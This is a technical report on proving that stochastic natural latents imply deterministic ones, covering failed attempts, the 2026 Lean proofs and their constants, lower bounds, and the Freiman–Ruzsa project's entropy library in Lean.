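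### Attempts at repair

Wentworth and Lorell first proposed a different measure of error, which summed out the latent before calculating a divergence so that errors would concern only predictions about the observables. A reader pointed out that every latent would then satisfy the redundancy conditions with zero error, because summing Λ out of P[X1,X2]·P[Λ|X2] always leaves P[X1,X2].

Their next idea was that the costs of imposing two conditions in succession should add up. A numerical search refuted the general version, but with help from a language model they proved it for the two redundancy conditions. Let P be the original distribution, S the distribution after resampling the latent from X2, and T the distribution after resampling it again, this time from X1. Then

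D(P‖T) ≤ I(Λ;X2|X1) + I(Λ;X1|X2).

The proof splits D(P‖T) into I(Λ;X2|X1) plus the average divergence from P[Λ|X1] to P[Λ'|X1]. These two distributions are averages over X2 of P[Λ|X1,X2] and P[Λ|X2], respectively. Averaging cannot increase the expected KL divergence, so the second term is at most I(Λ;X1|X2).

This inequality is correct, but it doesn't replace the lemma, which requires a bound on D(S‖T). D(P‖T) averages over the original distribution, while the error of the resampled latent averages over S. In the table with μ, Λ never differs from X1 under P, so D(P‖T) is at most 2μ. Under S, the high-error combination of X1 = 1 and Λ' = 0 has probability μ/2. KL divergence has no triangle inequality that would bound D(S‖T) using D(P‖T).

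We can recover the path argument by measuring errors with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of two distributions with their average. Its square root obeys a triangle inequality, and averaging doesn't increase it, so the same three steps give a valid factor of 9. But the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two distributions never exceeds one bit, however much information the variables contain, so a small value doesn't guarantee the low entropies that the translation theorems use. This version of the lemma also doesn't fix the gap in the merging argument.

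*Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* tries to construct a deterministic latent directly. Suppose some function Λ' of the observables has entropy I(X1,X2;Λ) and shares as much information with each observable as Λ does. Then

H(Λ'|X1) = I(X1,X2;Λ) − I(X1;Λ) = I(Λ;X2|X1),

and likewise for X2. The mediation errors of Λ and Λ' are also equal, so Λ' would be a deterministic latent with no loss at all. However, such a function often doesn't exist, because a small table allows only a few functions of its cells.

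### How much does removing the noise cost?

Gillen and Harwood tried to prove the conjecture themselves. They started from three deterministic latents that are always available: a constant, whose only error is I(X1;X2), and copies of X1 and X2, whose only errors are H(X1|X2) and H(X2|X1). As Harwood, in *Alfred Harwood's Shortform*, points out, the best deterministic latent therefore has a total error of at most

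min[I(X1;X2), H(X1|X2), H(X2|X1)].

If every stochastic latent had a total error of at least 1/n times this minimum, the conjecture would follow with a factor of n. They could not prove this bound, and a reader showed that it is false in general. Let X1 and X2 be strings of 2k random bits whose first halves are identical and whose second halves are independent. The shared half is an exact natural latent, but all three terms in the minimum equal k bits. A general proof therefore needs deterministic latents that copy only part of an observable.

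They also tried to write each stochastic latent as a random mixture of deterministic ones. Because KL divergence is convex, the mixture's error on the redundancy conditions is at most the average of the deterministic latents' errors. They needed a bound in the opposite direction, but the inequalities they found for this introduced a factor that could grow without limit.

The numerical results were more encouraging. For pairs of fair bits, Harwood reported that the best deterministic total was at most about twice the best stochastic total. *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (Gillen and Harwood, 2026) refined the largest ratio to about 1.82.

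The ratio is close to this peak when the bits disagree about 11% of the time. A copy and a constant are then equally good, each with a total error of half a bit. The best stochastic latent equals the common value about 95% of the time when the bits agree, and is random with equal odds when they disagree. Its mediation error is about 0.07 bits and each redundancy error is about 0.10, for a total of 0.275. When the bits disagree at least a quarter of the time, noise no longer helps, and the best latent of either kind that the search found was a constant.

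Gillen and Harwood came close to a proof for fair bits. They derived a formula for a candidate for the best stochastic latent and showed that any small change makes it worse, but they did not rule out a better latent that differs from it by more than a small change. Changing how often each bit equals 1 didn't produce a larger ratio.

They also searched over observables with three values each, using one optimizer to choose the distribution and a second to find its best latents. The largest reliable ratios were around 1.79. A few higher ratios came from runs in which the second optimizer had stopped at a poor solution. This problem gets worse quickly as the observables gain more values, so the search provides little evidence about large observables, where a failure of the conjecture might more easily go unnoticed.

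Gillen and Harwood thought the conjecture was probably true but had no promising approach to a general proof. In January 2026, they suggested that an automated theorem prover might solve it within a year or two.

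## What did the 2026 Lean proofs establish?

About seven months later, on 11 August 2026, David Lorell announced that Lean had checked a proof of the stochastic-to-deterministic theorem. He had spent about a month trying different ways of using language models to write statements and proofs in Lean, and had not managed to repair the 2025 argument. He published the code without a version in ordinary mathematical prose, and told a reader that he had not gone over the code's internals very carefully.

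Other people had tried the same thing. One of them spent about two weeks prompting Anthropic's model Claude Fable and got a purported proof of a similar result with a large constant. When he pushed the model to formalize the argument, it found and fixed flaws dozens of times. After another week he gave up because he couldn't tell how much of the proof was valid. In Lorell's case, the Lean kernel could check this.

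### The theorem

Let X1 and X2 be observables with finitely many values and any joint distribution. Then there is a function Γ of the two observables such that, for every latent Λ,

I(X1;X2|Γ) + H(Γ|X1) + H(Γ|X2) ≤ C · [I(X1;X2|Λ) + I(Λ;X2|X1) + I(Λ;X1|X2)].

The left side is the total error of Γ as a deterministic natural latent, and the bracket is the total error of Λ as a stochastic one. The constant C is the same for all distributions, however many values the observables have. Lorell's first proof gave C = 1771.

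The same deterministic latent Γ satisfies the bound for every stochastic latent Λ. A finite table allows only finitely many different functions of its cells, so one of them has the smallest total error, and we can always use that one as Γ. The code also contains a proof that some Λ attains the smallest possible total error for a stochastic latent. The theorem therefore shows that the best deterministic latent has at most C times the total error of the best stochastic one.

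The $500 bounty required a separate bound on each error. If each of the three errors of Λ is at most ε, their sum is at most 3ε, so each error of Γ is at most 3Cε, which is 5,313ε with C = 1771. This bound goes to zero as ε does, as it should, but it is far larger than the 2ε or 3ε that Wentworth and Lorell would have accepted.

We can now combine the result with the translation theorem. Suppose that Alice has a stochastic natural latent with total error T, and that Bob's latent ΛB mediates between the same observables. Alice can replace her latent with Γ, and then

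H(Γ|ΛB) ≤ I(X1;X2|ΛB) + C·T.

Bob's latent nearly determines the value of Γ, whereas before he could only generate a variable that behaved like Alice's. If C is 1771, T is 0.0001 bits and Bob's latent mediates exactly, then knowing his latent leaves at most 0.18 bits of uncertainty about Γ.

### What the constant is worth

The two batches of 1,000 coin tosses show how much the size of C matters. With the exact bias as the latent, the total stochastic error is about one bit, half a bit for each batch. A third batch of 1,000 tosses of the same coin is a better latent, even though it contains less information about the bias. Its three errors are equal by symmetry, and under the large-sample approximation each is ½ log(4/3), or 0.21 bits, for a total of 0.62 bits. The three batches are also an example of the triples that *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*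 recommended looking for, in which each variable nearly mediates between the other two.

One simple deterministic latent for the two batches is the frequency of heads in both batches together, rounded to steps about five times as wide as the sampling error of one batch. For a nearly fair coin, these steps are about 0.08 wide. Under the same approximation, the rounded frequency has a mediation error of 0.52 bits and a redundancy error of 0.36 bits for each batch. The total is about 1.25 bits, twice the total for the third batch. Narrower steps would make the rounded frequency harder to determine from one batch, and wider steps would leave more dependence between the batches.

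The theorem guarantees much less than this. Applied to the third batch, it gives a bound of 1,103 bits when C is 1771, 60 bits when C is 96 and still 4.4 bits when C is 7. All three bounds are larger than the total error of a constant latent, which is 3.9 bits, the mutual information between the batches.

Longer batches share more information, while the errors of the third batch stay the same, so the bound eventually becomes informative. But the shared information grows by only half a bit each time the batches double in length. For the bound to become informative, each batch would need more than 10^36 tosses with C = 96, but only about 2,000 with C = 7. Any finite constant settles the question of principle, but in this example the constant has to be in single digits for the bound to be informative about data that someone could collect.

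### From 1771 downwards

Lorell expected to reduce the constant soon and did not try to explain where 1771 came from. A contributor made the first improvement, lowering the constant to 698 with a proof that Claude Fable wrote by modifying Lorell's code. Claude Opus 5 rebuilt that version from a clean copy. All 8,734 build jobs succeeded, the code contained no "sorry", and the proof depended only on the three standard axioms.

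Opus 5 also noticed that the two main theorems, which other people would normally import, still had the constant 1771, while a separate theorem had the improved constant, 698. The statements with either constant were true and the kernel had accepted them, but anyone quoting 698 had to check which theorem they were quoting.

Contributors next reported a constant of 517, then 96 in another change to the same Lean repository, and later one below 7. Anyone relying on the last figure should first rebuild its proof, as was done for 698.

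One reason to keep reducing the constant is that the proof of a loose bound may not teach us much about natural latents. If the best possible constant is about 2, a proof of 500 can use very lossy steps that may have little to do with the problem. A contributor to the discussion therefore expected a proof of a nearly tight bound to be much more informative. Lorell wants a proof that people can follow, preferably one that constructs Γ.

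The 2025 post had planned to take such triples from data and compute the deterministic latent behind them, which requires a way to construct it. The theorem guarantees that a good deterministic latent exists whenever the triple is good enough, but it gives no efficient way to find one. We could try every function of the table's cells, treating functions that differ only in their labels as the same. There are 15 of these for a two-by-two table, 21,147 for three by three, and more than ten billion for four by four.

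### How small can the constant be?

A proof of an upper bound on C has to cover every distribution and every latent, but a single distribution is enough to prove a lower bound. For that distribution, we need a stochastic latent with a small total error and a proof that every function of the observables has a much larger total error. The stochastic latent doesn't have to be the best one.

The case of two fair bits that disagree with probability q shows how such a proof works. The four cells form a ring, in the order (0,0), (0,1), (1,1), (1,0), where neighbours share a row or a column. If Γ is not constant, its value changes at least twice around the ring. Each change is between the two cells of a single row or column, which have conditional probabilities q and 1 − q, so knowing only that row or column leaves h(q) bits of uncertainty about Γ. Each row and column has probability one half, so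 each change adds h(q)/2 to the redundancy errors, and two changes add h(q).

So no function except a constant has a total error below h(q), and a copy of X1 attains this. The constant and copy latents that Harwood used for his upper bound are therefore the best deterministic latents for fair bits, with a total of

min[1 − h(q), h(q)].

At q = 0.11 this is 0.4999 bits, while the noisy latent from Gillen and Harwood's search has a total of 0.2750 bits. The ratio is 1.817, so C must be at least 1.817.

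Lorell's numerical tests kept producing a ratio of about 1.838, and he took the true constant, C, to be around 2. Another contributor, satchlj, doubted that 1.838 was the limit, offered a Lean proof that C is greater than 1.9, and then published a repository for a lower bound of 1.948. A later calculation using interval arithmetic reportedly puts C above 2. Interval arithmetic replaces each number with a range that must contain the true value, so rounding errors cannot affect the conclusion. The calculation was done outside Lean, so its correctness also depends on the program that ran it.

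For two binary observables, contributors report a proof with a factor of 2. The example with q = 0.11 shows that this factor is nearly the best possible. The proof also implies that any distribution with a ratio above 2 must have at least one observable with three or more values. Gillen and Harwood's search over observables with three values each had found no reliable example of such a distribution.

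### Maximal correlation

Part of the proof of 698 uses maximal correlation, a measure of dependence due to Hirschfeld, Gebelein and Rényi. It is the largest possible correlation between a function f(X1) and a function g(X2). It is zero when X1 and X2 are independent. In a finite table, it is one when they have a non-constant common part, because f and g can then both compute that part.

Unlike the Gács–Körner common information, maximal correlation does not collapse when a little noise is added. In the two-block table from the first section, moving a total probability of 0.01 to cells outside the blocks reduces the common information to zero. But the row's block and the column's block still have a correlation of 0.98, so the maximal correlation is at least 0.98.

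This makes it useful for the approximate theorem. A short calculation shows how it restricts a latent with small redundancy errors. The two errors, measured in natural units, are the average KL divergences from P[Λ|X1,X2] to P[Λ|X1] and to P[Λ|X2]. Squared Hellinger distance is never larger than KL divergence. If we go from P[Λ|X1] to P[Λ|X2] through P[Λ|X1,X2], the triangle inequality therefore gives an average squared distance of at most

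2·[I(Λ;X2|X1) + I(Λ;X1|X2)].

Now suppose that the maximal correlation is ρ. For each value λ, the function √P[λ|X1] can't follow √P[λ|X2] more closely than ρ allows, so the average squared difference between them is at least 1 − ρ times the sum of their variances. If V is the sum of these variances over all values of λ, then

(1 − ρ)·V ≤ 2·[I(Λ;X2|X1) + I(Λ;X1|X2)].

When ρ is well below one, a latent with small redundancy errors can hardly vary with the observables. When ρ is close to one, some function of X1 nearly matches some function of X2, which suggests where to cut the table into blocks.

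Unlike the 2025 proof, this calculation doesn't convert Hellinger distances back into KL divergences. But a full proof has to return to entropies, and a small V isn't enough for this. In the previous section's table with μ, copying X1 gives a total error of 2μ bits. When μ is small, a constant latent does much worse, even though the maximal correlation is only about 0.71. Its error is the mutual information, roughly μ·log(1/μ) bits, and the ratio of this to 2μ grows without limit as μ shrinks. The rare cases contribute very little to the variances but carry many bits each.

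The proof of 698 combines maximal correlation with other tools that apply to exactly two observables. It treats the average of a product f(X1)g(X2) as a bilinear form, linear in f and in g separately. It then bounds this average with Hölder's inequality, which limits the average of a product by the sizes of its factors. The proof also uses the distribution that the observables would have if they were independent but each kept its own distribution.

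### Why the errors are added together

The theorem allows Γ to have a larger mediation error than Λ in exchange for smaller redundancy errors, or the reverse. One reader wanted a stronger result, in which Γ must mediate at least as well as Λ and its redundancy errors are at most a constant times those of Λ. Another reader posted a counterexample found by Claude Opus 5.

Let X1 and X2 be fair bits that disagree with probability q = 0.1. The latent Λ reveals X1 with probability λ = 0.1, independently of both bits, and is otherwise blank. When Λ is blank, X1 and X2 keep all their dependence, so the mediation error is (1 − λ)·I(X1;X2). Given X2, X1 still has h(q) bits of entropy, which Λ reveals with probability λ, so the redundancy error I(Λ;X1|X2) is λ·h(q). The other redundancy error is zero.

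| Latent | Mediation error | Redundancy errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 with probability 0.1, otherwise blank | 0.478 | 0.047 | 0.525 |
| A constant | 0.531 | 0 | 0.531 |
| A copy of X1 | 0 | 0.469 | 0.469 |

The constant function mediates slightly worse than Λ, so the stronger version excludes it. The argument with the ring of cells shows that every other function has redundancy errors of at least 0.469 bits, ten times the 0.047 bits of Λ. In general, the loss is a factor of 1/λ, where λ is the probability that Λ reveals X1. If that probability is one in a thousand, the factor is a thousand, so no fixed factor can bound the loss in every case.

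The totals show no such loss. Λ is a random choice between the copy and the constant, and its total error is the corresponding average of theirs:

(1 − λ)·I(X1;X2) + λ·h(q).

An average can't be smaller than both of the numbers in it, so for any λ, the better of the two deterministic latents has a total error no larger than Λ's. In the example, copying X1 gives a smaller total error than Λ. A noisy latent can achieve any trade-off between mediation and redundancy by tossing a suitably biased coin, but a deterministic latent has only finitely many options. If it has to meet a target for mediation error with no slack, it may have to overshoot the target by a lot.

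This family of examples cannot refute a slightly weaker version of the claim, which allows Γ up to twice the mediation error of Λ. When λ is at most one half, Γ can be the constant, which has no redundancy errors. For larger λ, Γ can be the copy, which loses a factor of less than two. This doesn't prove the weaker version for other distributions.

We can express the same idea by putting a weight w on the mediation error. The question is then whether a single constant K works for every weight. That is, whether for every w and every latent Λ there is a function Γ with

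w·MΓ + RΓ ≤ K·(w·MΛ + RΛ),

where M is a latent's mediation error and R is the sum of its redundancy errors. The 2026 theorem is the case w = 1. For other weights it gives a constant that grows with w or with 1/w, so it doesn't answer the question.

A single K that worked for every w would bound each kind of error separately. If neither error of Λ is zero, setting w = RΛ/MΛ makes the right side 2K·RΛ, so RΓ ≤ 2K·RΛ and MΓ ≤ 2K·MΛ. A latent with a very small redundancy error and a moderate mediation error would then have a deterministic replacement whose redundancy error was at most 2K times the original. Under the 2026 theorem, a moderate mediation error also weakens the guarantee for redundancy.

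### More than two observables

Working mainly with GPT-5.6, satchlj produced a Lean proof for any number of observables, with a bound that depends on how many there are. He had intended it for ordinary redundancy but realized after announcing it that the statement he had proved, though correct, covered only weak redundancy. He then extended the code to every case between weak and ordinary redundancy, in which the latent can be recovered after dropping any fixed number of observables.

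For ordinary redundancy, a short argument also gives a bound from the theorem for two observables. Let Λ be a stochastic natural latent over n observables, with mediation error m. Let ri be I(Λ; the other observables|Xi), and let T be the sum of m and all the ri.

First apply the two-observable theorem to X1 and X2. It gives a function Γ of these two whose total error over the pair is at most C·(m + r1 + r2). Λ is a mediator between X1 and X2, and Γ is a redund over them, so Λ nearly determines Γ. Any other observable Xi gives nearly all the information about Λ that the observables together give. For i from 3 to n we therefore get

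H(Γ|Xi) ≤ H(Γ|Λ) + I(Γ;Λ|Xi) ≤ m + H(Γ|X1) + H(Γ|X2) + ri.

So every observable nearly determines Γ, although we constructed it from only two of them.

For mediation, add the observables one at a time. Since Γ is a function of the first two, the dependence between Xi and the earlier observables given Γ is at most their dependence given Λ, plus I(Xi;Λ|Γ). The first parts sum to at most m. The extra term is small because Λ tells us little about the observables once Γ is known:

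I(Xi;Λ|Γ) ≤ I(X1;X2|Γ) + r1 + r2.

The total error of Γ over all n observables is at most (n − 1)(C + 1)·T. For three observables and C = 96, this bound is 194·T.

Much of the bound's growth with n is avoidable when Λ is a good mediator. We can choose which two observables to start from, and the two with the smallest redundancy errors together account for at most 2/n of the total. Starting from those two gives a bound of (n − 1)(C + 1)·m plus (2C + 3) times the sum of the redundancy errors. If Λ mediates exactly, as the bias of a coin does, the first term is zero and the bound is 2C + 3 times that sum for any number of observables.

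## What does the entropy library of the Freiman–Ruzsa project contain?

The proofs in the previous sections use a few facts about Shannon entropy, mainly the chain rule and the non-negativity of conditional mutual information. Mathlib has no Shannon entropy, so a Lean formalization has to prove these facts or import them from another project. The PFR project needed them in 2023 to check a proof in additive combinatorics, which studies how sets behave under addition.

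### The conjecture and its proof

Let A be a non-empty set of n-bit strings, which are added bit by bit modulo 2, and let A + A be the set of all sums of two members of A. If A is a subspace, A + A is no larger than A. The polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, which Katalin Marton first proposed, concerns sets for which A + A is at most K times as large as A. PFR's *The Polynomial Freiman-Ruzsa Conjecture* gives the result that at most 2K^12 cosets (shifted copies) of some subspace no larger than A are enough to cover A. For example, if A is any half of a larger subspace, A + A is at most twice as large as A, so K can be 2. Two cosets are then enough, although the theorem allows 8,192. In earlier theorems, the number of cosets grew faster than any power of K.

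Timothy Gowers, Ben Green, Freddie Manners and Terence Tao proved the conjecture in November 2023 by replacing sets with random variables. They measure how far two variables are from being uniform on cosets of the same subspace by the entropic Ruzsa distance,

d[X;Y] = H(X' − Y') − ½H(X) − ½H(Y),

where X' and Y' are independent and have the distributions of X and Y. If X is uniform on a set A as above, d[X;X] is at most log K. Starting from two variables X1⁰ and X2⁰ that are uniform on A, the proof looks for the pair X1, X2 that minimizes

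τ[X1;X2] = d[X1;X2] + η·d[X1⁰;X1] + η·d[X2⁰;X2],

with η a small positive constant. The last two terms keep the new pair close to A. As Tao (2023), in *Formalizing F_2^n*, explains, a minimum exists because the probability distributions on a finite group form a compact set. If d[X1;X2] were positive at the minimum, adding copies of the variables and conditioning on some of the sums would give a pair with a smaller τ. The distance is therefore zero, and X1 and X2 are uniform on cosets of one subspace, which is the subspace that the theorem needs. Showing that a smaller τ exists takes a long series of entropy inequalities, with terms such as I(Y1+Y2; Y1+Y3 | Y1+Y2+Y3+Y4).

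### From November 2023 to the later extensions

In *Welcome!*, Tao (2023) proposed on 13 November 2023 to formalize the 28-page paper in Lean. He was already confident that the proof was correct and mainly wanted to learn how a collaborative formalization works. He expected Appendix A, which contains the entropy inequalities, to be the hardest part. Yaël Dillies had the project running within 48 hours. In *Entropy*, Dillies (2023) reported on 15 November having stated most of the basic entropy lemmas and proved most of those. Lean accepted the main theorem without a "sorry" on 5 December.

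Tao's forecast was partly right. In *Project completed! Thoughts and reflections?* (Tao, 2023), Rémy Degenne, who had earlier written Mathlib's treatment of independence, reported that he had contributed more than 5,000 lines, all on the entropy notions in the appendix. But the last serious obstacle was a fact about independence that the blueprint had not mentioned. If A, B, C, D and E are independent variables, then so are the groups (A, C), (B, D) and E. In *Probability in the form. of P. Freiman Ruzsa*, a thread begun by Morrison (2024), Tao recalled that this was the second-to-last gap the contributors filled. It was difficult because in Lean the type of a group of variables depends on which variables are in it. Once they found a better way to write the statement, the proof was fairly easy.

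Formalizing the paper revealed only minor typos. Patrick Massot, who created the blueprint software, warned against taking the speed as typical. In his experience, a famous mathematician can get fifteen people to work on a project at once, and other projects take much longer.

In a second stage, an argument by Jyun-Jie Liao reduced the theorem's exponent from 12 to 11, and a refinement later gave 9. Contributors also proved a version for abelian groups of bounded torsion, where some fixed multiple of every element is zero, and a weaker version for the integers. Checking the integer version exposed an error. In Tao (2023), *Outstanding tasks, version 8.0*, Mauricio Collares reported in January 2024 that one step of the blueprint needed the reverse of the available inequality. Thomas Bloom, who had adapted the proof from a published paper, confirmed that he had taken an invalid shortcut and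 offered a short repair.

### How the library defines entropy

The blueprint chapter PFR's *Shannon entropy inequalities* treats a random variable as a measurable function X from a sample space Ω to a set S of values. A measure μ gives the probability of each event in Ω. The library has this notation for the four basic quantities:

```lean
H[X ; μ]          -- entropy
H[X | Y ; μ]      -- conditional entropy
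I[X : Y ; μ]      -- mutual information
I[X : Y | Z ; μ]  -- conditional mutual information
```

The library defines entropy by the usual formula. It defines the conditional entropy of X given Y as the average over y of the entropy of X under μ conditioned on Y = y. Mutual information is H[X] + H[Y] − H[⟨X, Y⟩], where ⟨X, Y⟩ is the pair, and conditional mutual information is the average over z of the same expression conditioned on Z = z. The library proves H(Y|X) = H(X,Y) − H(X) as a theorem, whereas the first section of this report used it as the definition of H(Y|X).

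If a user writes H[X] without μ, Lean uses the default measure attached to Ω. Among the contributors, Dillies wanted lemmas to take μ explicitly, while Sébastien Gouëzel wanted to keep it implicit, as is usual in probability theory. The notation allows both. The explicit form is useful when two agents have different distributions over the same variables.

Slightly abridged, the chain rule in PFR's *Entropy and conditional entropy* looks like this:

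```lean
theorem chain_rule
    (μ : Measure Ω) [IsZeroOrProbabilityMeasure μ] -- total mass 0 or 1
    (hX : Measurable X) [FiniteRange X]            -- finitely many values
    (hY : Measurable Y) [FiniteRange Y]            -- the same for Y
    : H[⟨X, Y⟩ ; μ] = H[Y ; μ] + H[X | Y ; μ]
```

The last line is the theorem, and the lines above it are its hypotheses. Lean tries to find those in square brackets automatically, but the user must supply proofs that X and Y are measurable. The full statement also requires the sets of values to be countable and each value to be a measurable event. Both conditions hold for ordinary finite sets.

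### The main lemmas

PFR's *Applications of Jensen's inequality* begins with the fact that the function h(x) = x·log(1/x) is strictly concave, so h of an average is at least the average of h. This gives I[X : Y] ≥ 0, which is equivalent to H[X | Y] ≤ H[X]. Applying this last inequality for each value of a third variable Z, and averaging, gives H[X | Y, Z] ≤ H[X | Z]. The blueprint repeatedly derives conditional inequalities from unconditional ones this way.

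The lemmas that later proofs are most likely to use are these, with their Lean names where they help:

- Chain rules: `chain_rule` above, and `cond_chain_rule`, which is H[X, Y | Z] = H[Y | Z] + H[X | Y, Z].
- Non-negativity: `condMutualInfo_nonneg`, which is I[X : Y | Z] ≥ 0.
- Submodularity: `entropy_submodular`, which is H[X | Y, Z] ≤ H[X | Z]. An equivalent form is H[X, Y, Z] + H[Z] ≤ H[X, Z] + H[Y, Z].
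- Data processing: applying a function to a variable cannot increase its entropy or the information it shares with another. The most general version, `condMutual_comp_comp_le`, is I[f(X) : g(Y) | Z] ≤ I[X : Y | Z].
- Relabelling: an injective function changes none of these quantities, whether we apply it to a variable or to the condition.

The library also contains proofs of when the inequalities become equalities. Mutual information is zero if and only if the variables are independent, and conditional mutual information is zero if and only if they are conditionally independent. The entropy of X equals the logarithm of the number of values X can take if and only if X is uniform. A variable with zero entropy is constant with probability 1. These results need a converse to Jensen's inequality. Heather Macbeth couldn't find one in Mathlib, so she proved one for the project.

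Another lemma states that some value of X has probability at least exp(−H[X]). This is the unconditional form of the guessing bound in the section on approximation errors.

The averaging method is easy on paper, but Degenne found a more convenient route for the conditional chain rule and submodularity. He defined entropy for Markov kernels, which have nothing to do with the kernel that checks Lean proofs. A Markov kernel κ assigns a probability distribution κ(t) to each value t of some variable. If t has distribution μ, then Hk[κ, μ] is the average entropy of these distributions. When t can take only one value, this is ordinary entropy. When t is the value of Y and κ(t) is the distribution of X given Y = t, it is H[X | Y]. One theorem about kernels therefore covers both cases. The chain rule becomes

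Hk[κ ⊗ₖ η, μ] = Hk[κ, μ] + Hk[η, μ ⊗ₘ κ].

We draw t from μ, then x from κ(t), then y from η(t,x). The left side is the uncertainty about the pair (x,y) given t. The right side is the uncertainty about x given t plus the uncertainty about y given t and x.

### Independent copies

The definition of d[X;Y] uses independent copies of X and Y, although the originals may be dependent or live on different sample spaces. We can build these copies on a product space, whose points are pairs (ω,ω'), by letting X' depend only on ω and Y' only on ω'. The product measure makes X' and Y' independent.

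We construct conditionally independent copies of X given Y by drawing y from the distribution of Y, then drawing X1 and X2 separately from the distribution of X given Y = y. Each has the same joint distribution with Y as X does, and the two are independent given Y. Tao expected to need this construction only once, in the first lemma of Appendix A. Resampling a latent from an observable, as in the failed proof of 2025, is a similar construction.

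The copies are functions on a new sample space, so in Lean they are different objects from the original variables. Lemmas about identically distributed variables relate the entropies of the two. If (X, Y) and (X', Y') have the same joint distribution, then H[X | Y] = H[X' | Y'] and I[X : Y] = I[X' : Y'], even if the pairs are defined on different sample spaces. When copies X and Y are conditionally independent given Z, the library also gives their joint entropy with Z, H[X, Y, Z] = H[X, Z] + H[Y, Z] − H[Z].

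### Units, finite range and default values

The library uses natural logarithms, so a fair coin has an entropy of log 2, about 0.693, instead of one bit. Dividing by log 2 converts any result to bits. Inequalities that only compare sums of entropies, such as the stochastic-to-deterministic theorem, are the same in either unit.

Before the project began, Tao described four levels of generality. The first covers variables on a finite sample space with a finite set of values. The second allows any sample space, the third also lets the finitely many values lie in an infinite set, and the fourth allows countably many values. The original theorem needed only the first level, but the project started at the second, requiring the type S of a variable's values to be finite (`Fintype`). This was too restrictive for integer variables, because no finite set of integers containing 1 is closed under addition.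 For example, if X and Y take values from 0 to 10, their sum can reach 20. In December 2023, the contributors therefore replaced this requirement in the entropy and Ruzsa distance files with `FiniteRange`, which requires only that the variable take finitely many values. According to a comment in PFR's *Entropy of a measure*, a further goal is to allow any variable with finite entropy.

All four quantities are ordinary real numbers, which makes subtraction easy but rules out infinite values. Lean also requires a function to return a value for every input of the right type, so the definitions produce numbers even where they make no sense as measures of information. Suppose X is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Each value has probability zero, so every term in the entropy sum is zero, and the library gives H[X] = 0. The theorem that a variable with zero entropy is constant requires finite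 range, and without that requirement this X would be a counterexample.

Conditioning has a similar default. If Y = y has probability zero, conditioning on it gives the zero measure, whose entropy the library sets to zero. This is harmless when Y has finitely many values, because values with probability zero have no weight in the average. But if Z is continuous, every value has probability zero, so I[X : Y | Z] is zero however strongly X and Y depend on each other. With this definition, the mediation error for a continuous latent, such as the exact bias of a coin, would always be zero.

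The theorem also requires μ to have total mass 0 or 1, because the library rescales a measure to total mass 1 before taking its entropy but does not rescale the weights in a conditional entropy. If μ had total mass 2, H[X] would stay the same while H[X | Y] doubled, and the chain rule would usually fail. Allowing mass 0 lets the theorem apply even after conditioning on an impossible event.

### KL divergence with real values

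KL divergence raises the problem of infinity more directly. Its non-negativity follows from the log-sum inequality, which says that for non-negative numbers as and bs,

Σ as·log(as/bs) ≥ (Σ as)·log(Σ as / Σ bs).

If both lists are probability distributions, the right side is zero and the left side is the KL divergence. On paper, the left side is infinite if some b_s is zero and a_s is not. PFR's *Entropy function* excludes this case by assumption, because Lean sets both division by zero and log 0 to zero. For example, suppose the true distribution is a fair coin and the other gives heads probability 1. In Lean, the term for tails is zero and the term for heads is ½·log(½), so the sum is −0.347 instead of infinity. The project's own file on KL divergence also uses real numbers, so its theorem on non-negativity needs the same assumption.

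Mathlib's function klDiv instead takes values from 0 to infinity, inclusive, according to the documentation in *Kullback-Leibler divergence*. It is infinite if the first measure gives positive mass to an event that has zero mass under the second, or if the log-likelihood ratio has no finite integral. Otherwise it is the integral of that ratio, plus a correction that is zero when the two measures have equal total mass. CommunicationComplexity's *KL Divergence* proves that on a finite space, klDiv equals either the usual finite sum or infinity.

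Subtraction is awkward in Mathlib's extended non-negative numbers because 1 − 2 equals 0. A proof that moves terms from one side of an equation to the other has to check each time that the subtraction hasn't been cut off at 0. Real numbers avoid this but need extra hypotheses wherever infinity might occur. Augusto (2026), in *generic shannon entropy formalization mathlib4*, also raised the question of which type to use for entropy.

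### The library today and what Mathlib has

The project is still maintained. It now has a Palomar record that pairs a file of theorem statements with a file of proofs. Comparator, the tool described in the first section, compares the two files for six main theorems, including the versions with exponents 12 and 9. The statement file contains six deliberate "sorry" placeholders, one for each theorem, and the repository has no others. The six theorems don't include the entropy versions of the conjecture. Palomar allows the statement file to import only Lean and Mathlib, and Mathlib has neither Shannon entropy nor the entropic Ruzsa distance.

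Reservoir's *PFR*, a page in Lean's package index, lists two other packages that use PFR: a workbench for formalizing questions in AI safety and a library of theoretical computer science. The index gives version 4.33.0 for the first and 4.25.0 for the second, which look like Lean version numbers. The versions matter because a project normally has to use the same version of Lean and Mathlib as the packages it imports, and code written for one version may not compile with another.

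Dillies began moving the project's general results into Mathlib soon after the main proof was finished. An older version of the project's home page, also titled *The Polynomial Freiman-Ruzsa Conjecture* (PFR), lists 22 files that depend on no other PFR file and so were ready to move. They include the definition of finite range, facts about h(x) and results on conditional probability, but not the main entropy files. In May 2025, Srinivas (2025) asked in *Has Entropy been upstreamed to Mathlib* whether Mathlib had the definition of entropy. Degenne replied that it did not and suggested building entropy from klDiv instead.

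For a distribution P on N values, the formula is

H(P) = log N − D(P‖uniform).

For example, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has a divergence of 0.368 from a fair coin, so its entropy is 0.693 − 0.368 = 0.325 in natural units, which equals the 0.469 bits given in the first section. Mutual information is the divergence between the joint distribution of two variables and the product of their separate distributions. Both definitions would let Mathlib reuse theorems about klDiv, but would also bring in the extended numbers.

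In February 2026, a proposal to define entropy in Mathlib for discrete distributions was under discussion, and Degenne pointed out that klDiv still lacked its two most important theorems, the chain rule and the data processing inequality. He had proved data processing in a separate project, but the proof he wanted for Mathlib was waiting for a conditional form of Jensen's inequality. The chain rule has since arrived. In *Chain rule for the Kullback-Leibler divergence*, μ and ν are measures for a first variable, and κ and η are Markov kernels that give the distribution of a second variable for each value of the first. Write μκ for the joint measure built from μ and κ, and similarly for the other pairs. The theorem is then

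D(μκ‖νη) = D(μ‖ν) + D(μκ‖μη).

The last term is usually written as the average divergence between κ and η. Mathlib's version instead uses the divergence between two joint measures, because in very general spaces the function being averaged might not be measurable. The two forms are equal for finite observables. Applying the rule repeatedly gives the formula for a Bayes net's error as a sum with one term per variable.

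## Could that library carry the natural latent theorems?

The PFR entropy library has almost everything needed for the basic theorem about natural latents, if the latents take finitely many values. It has only part of the construction needed for translation between two separate models. The stochastic-to-deterministic theorem depends mainly on analysis from outside the library.

### The basic theorem

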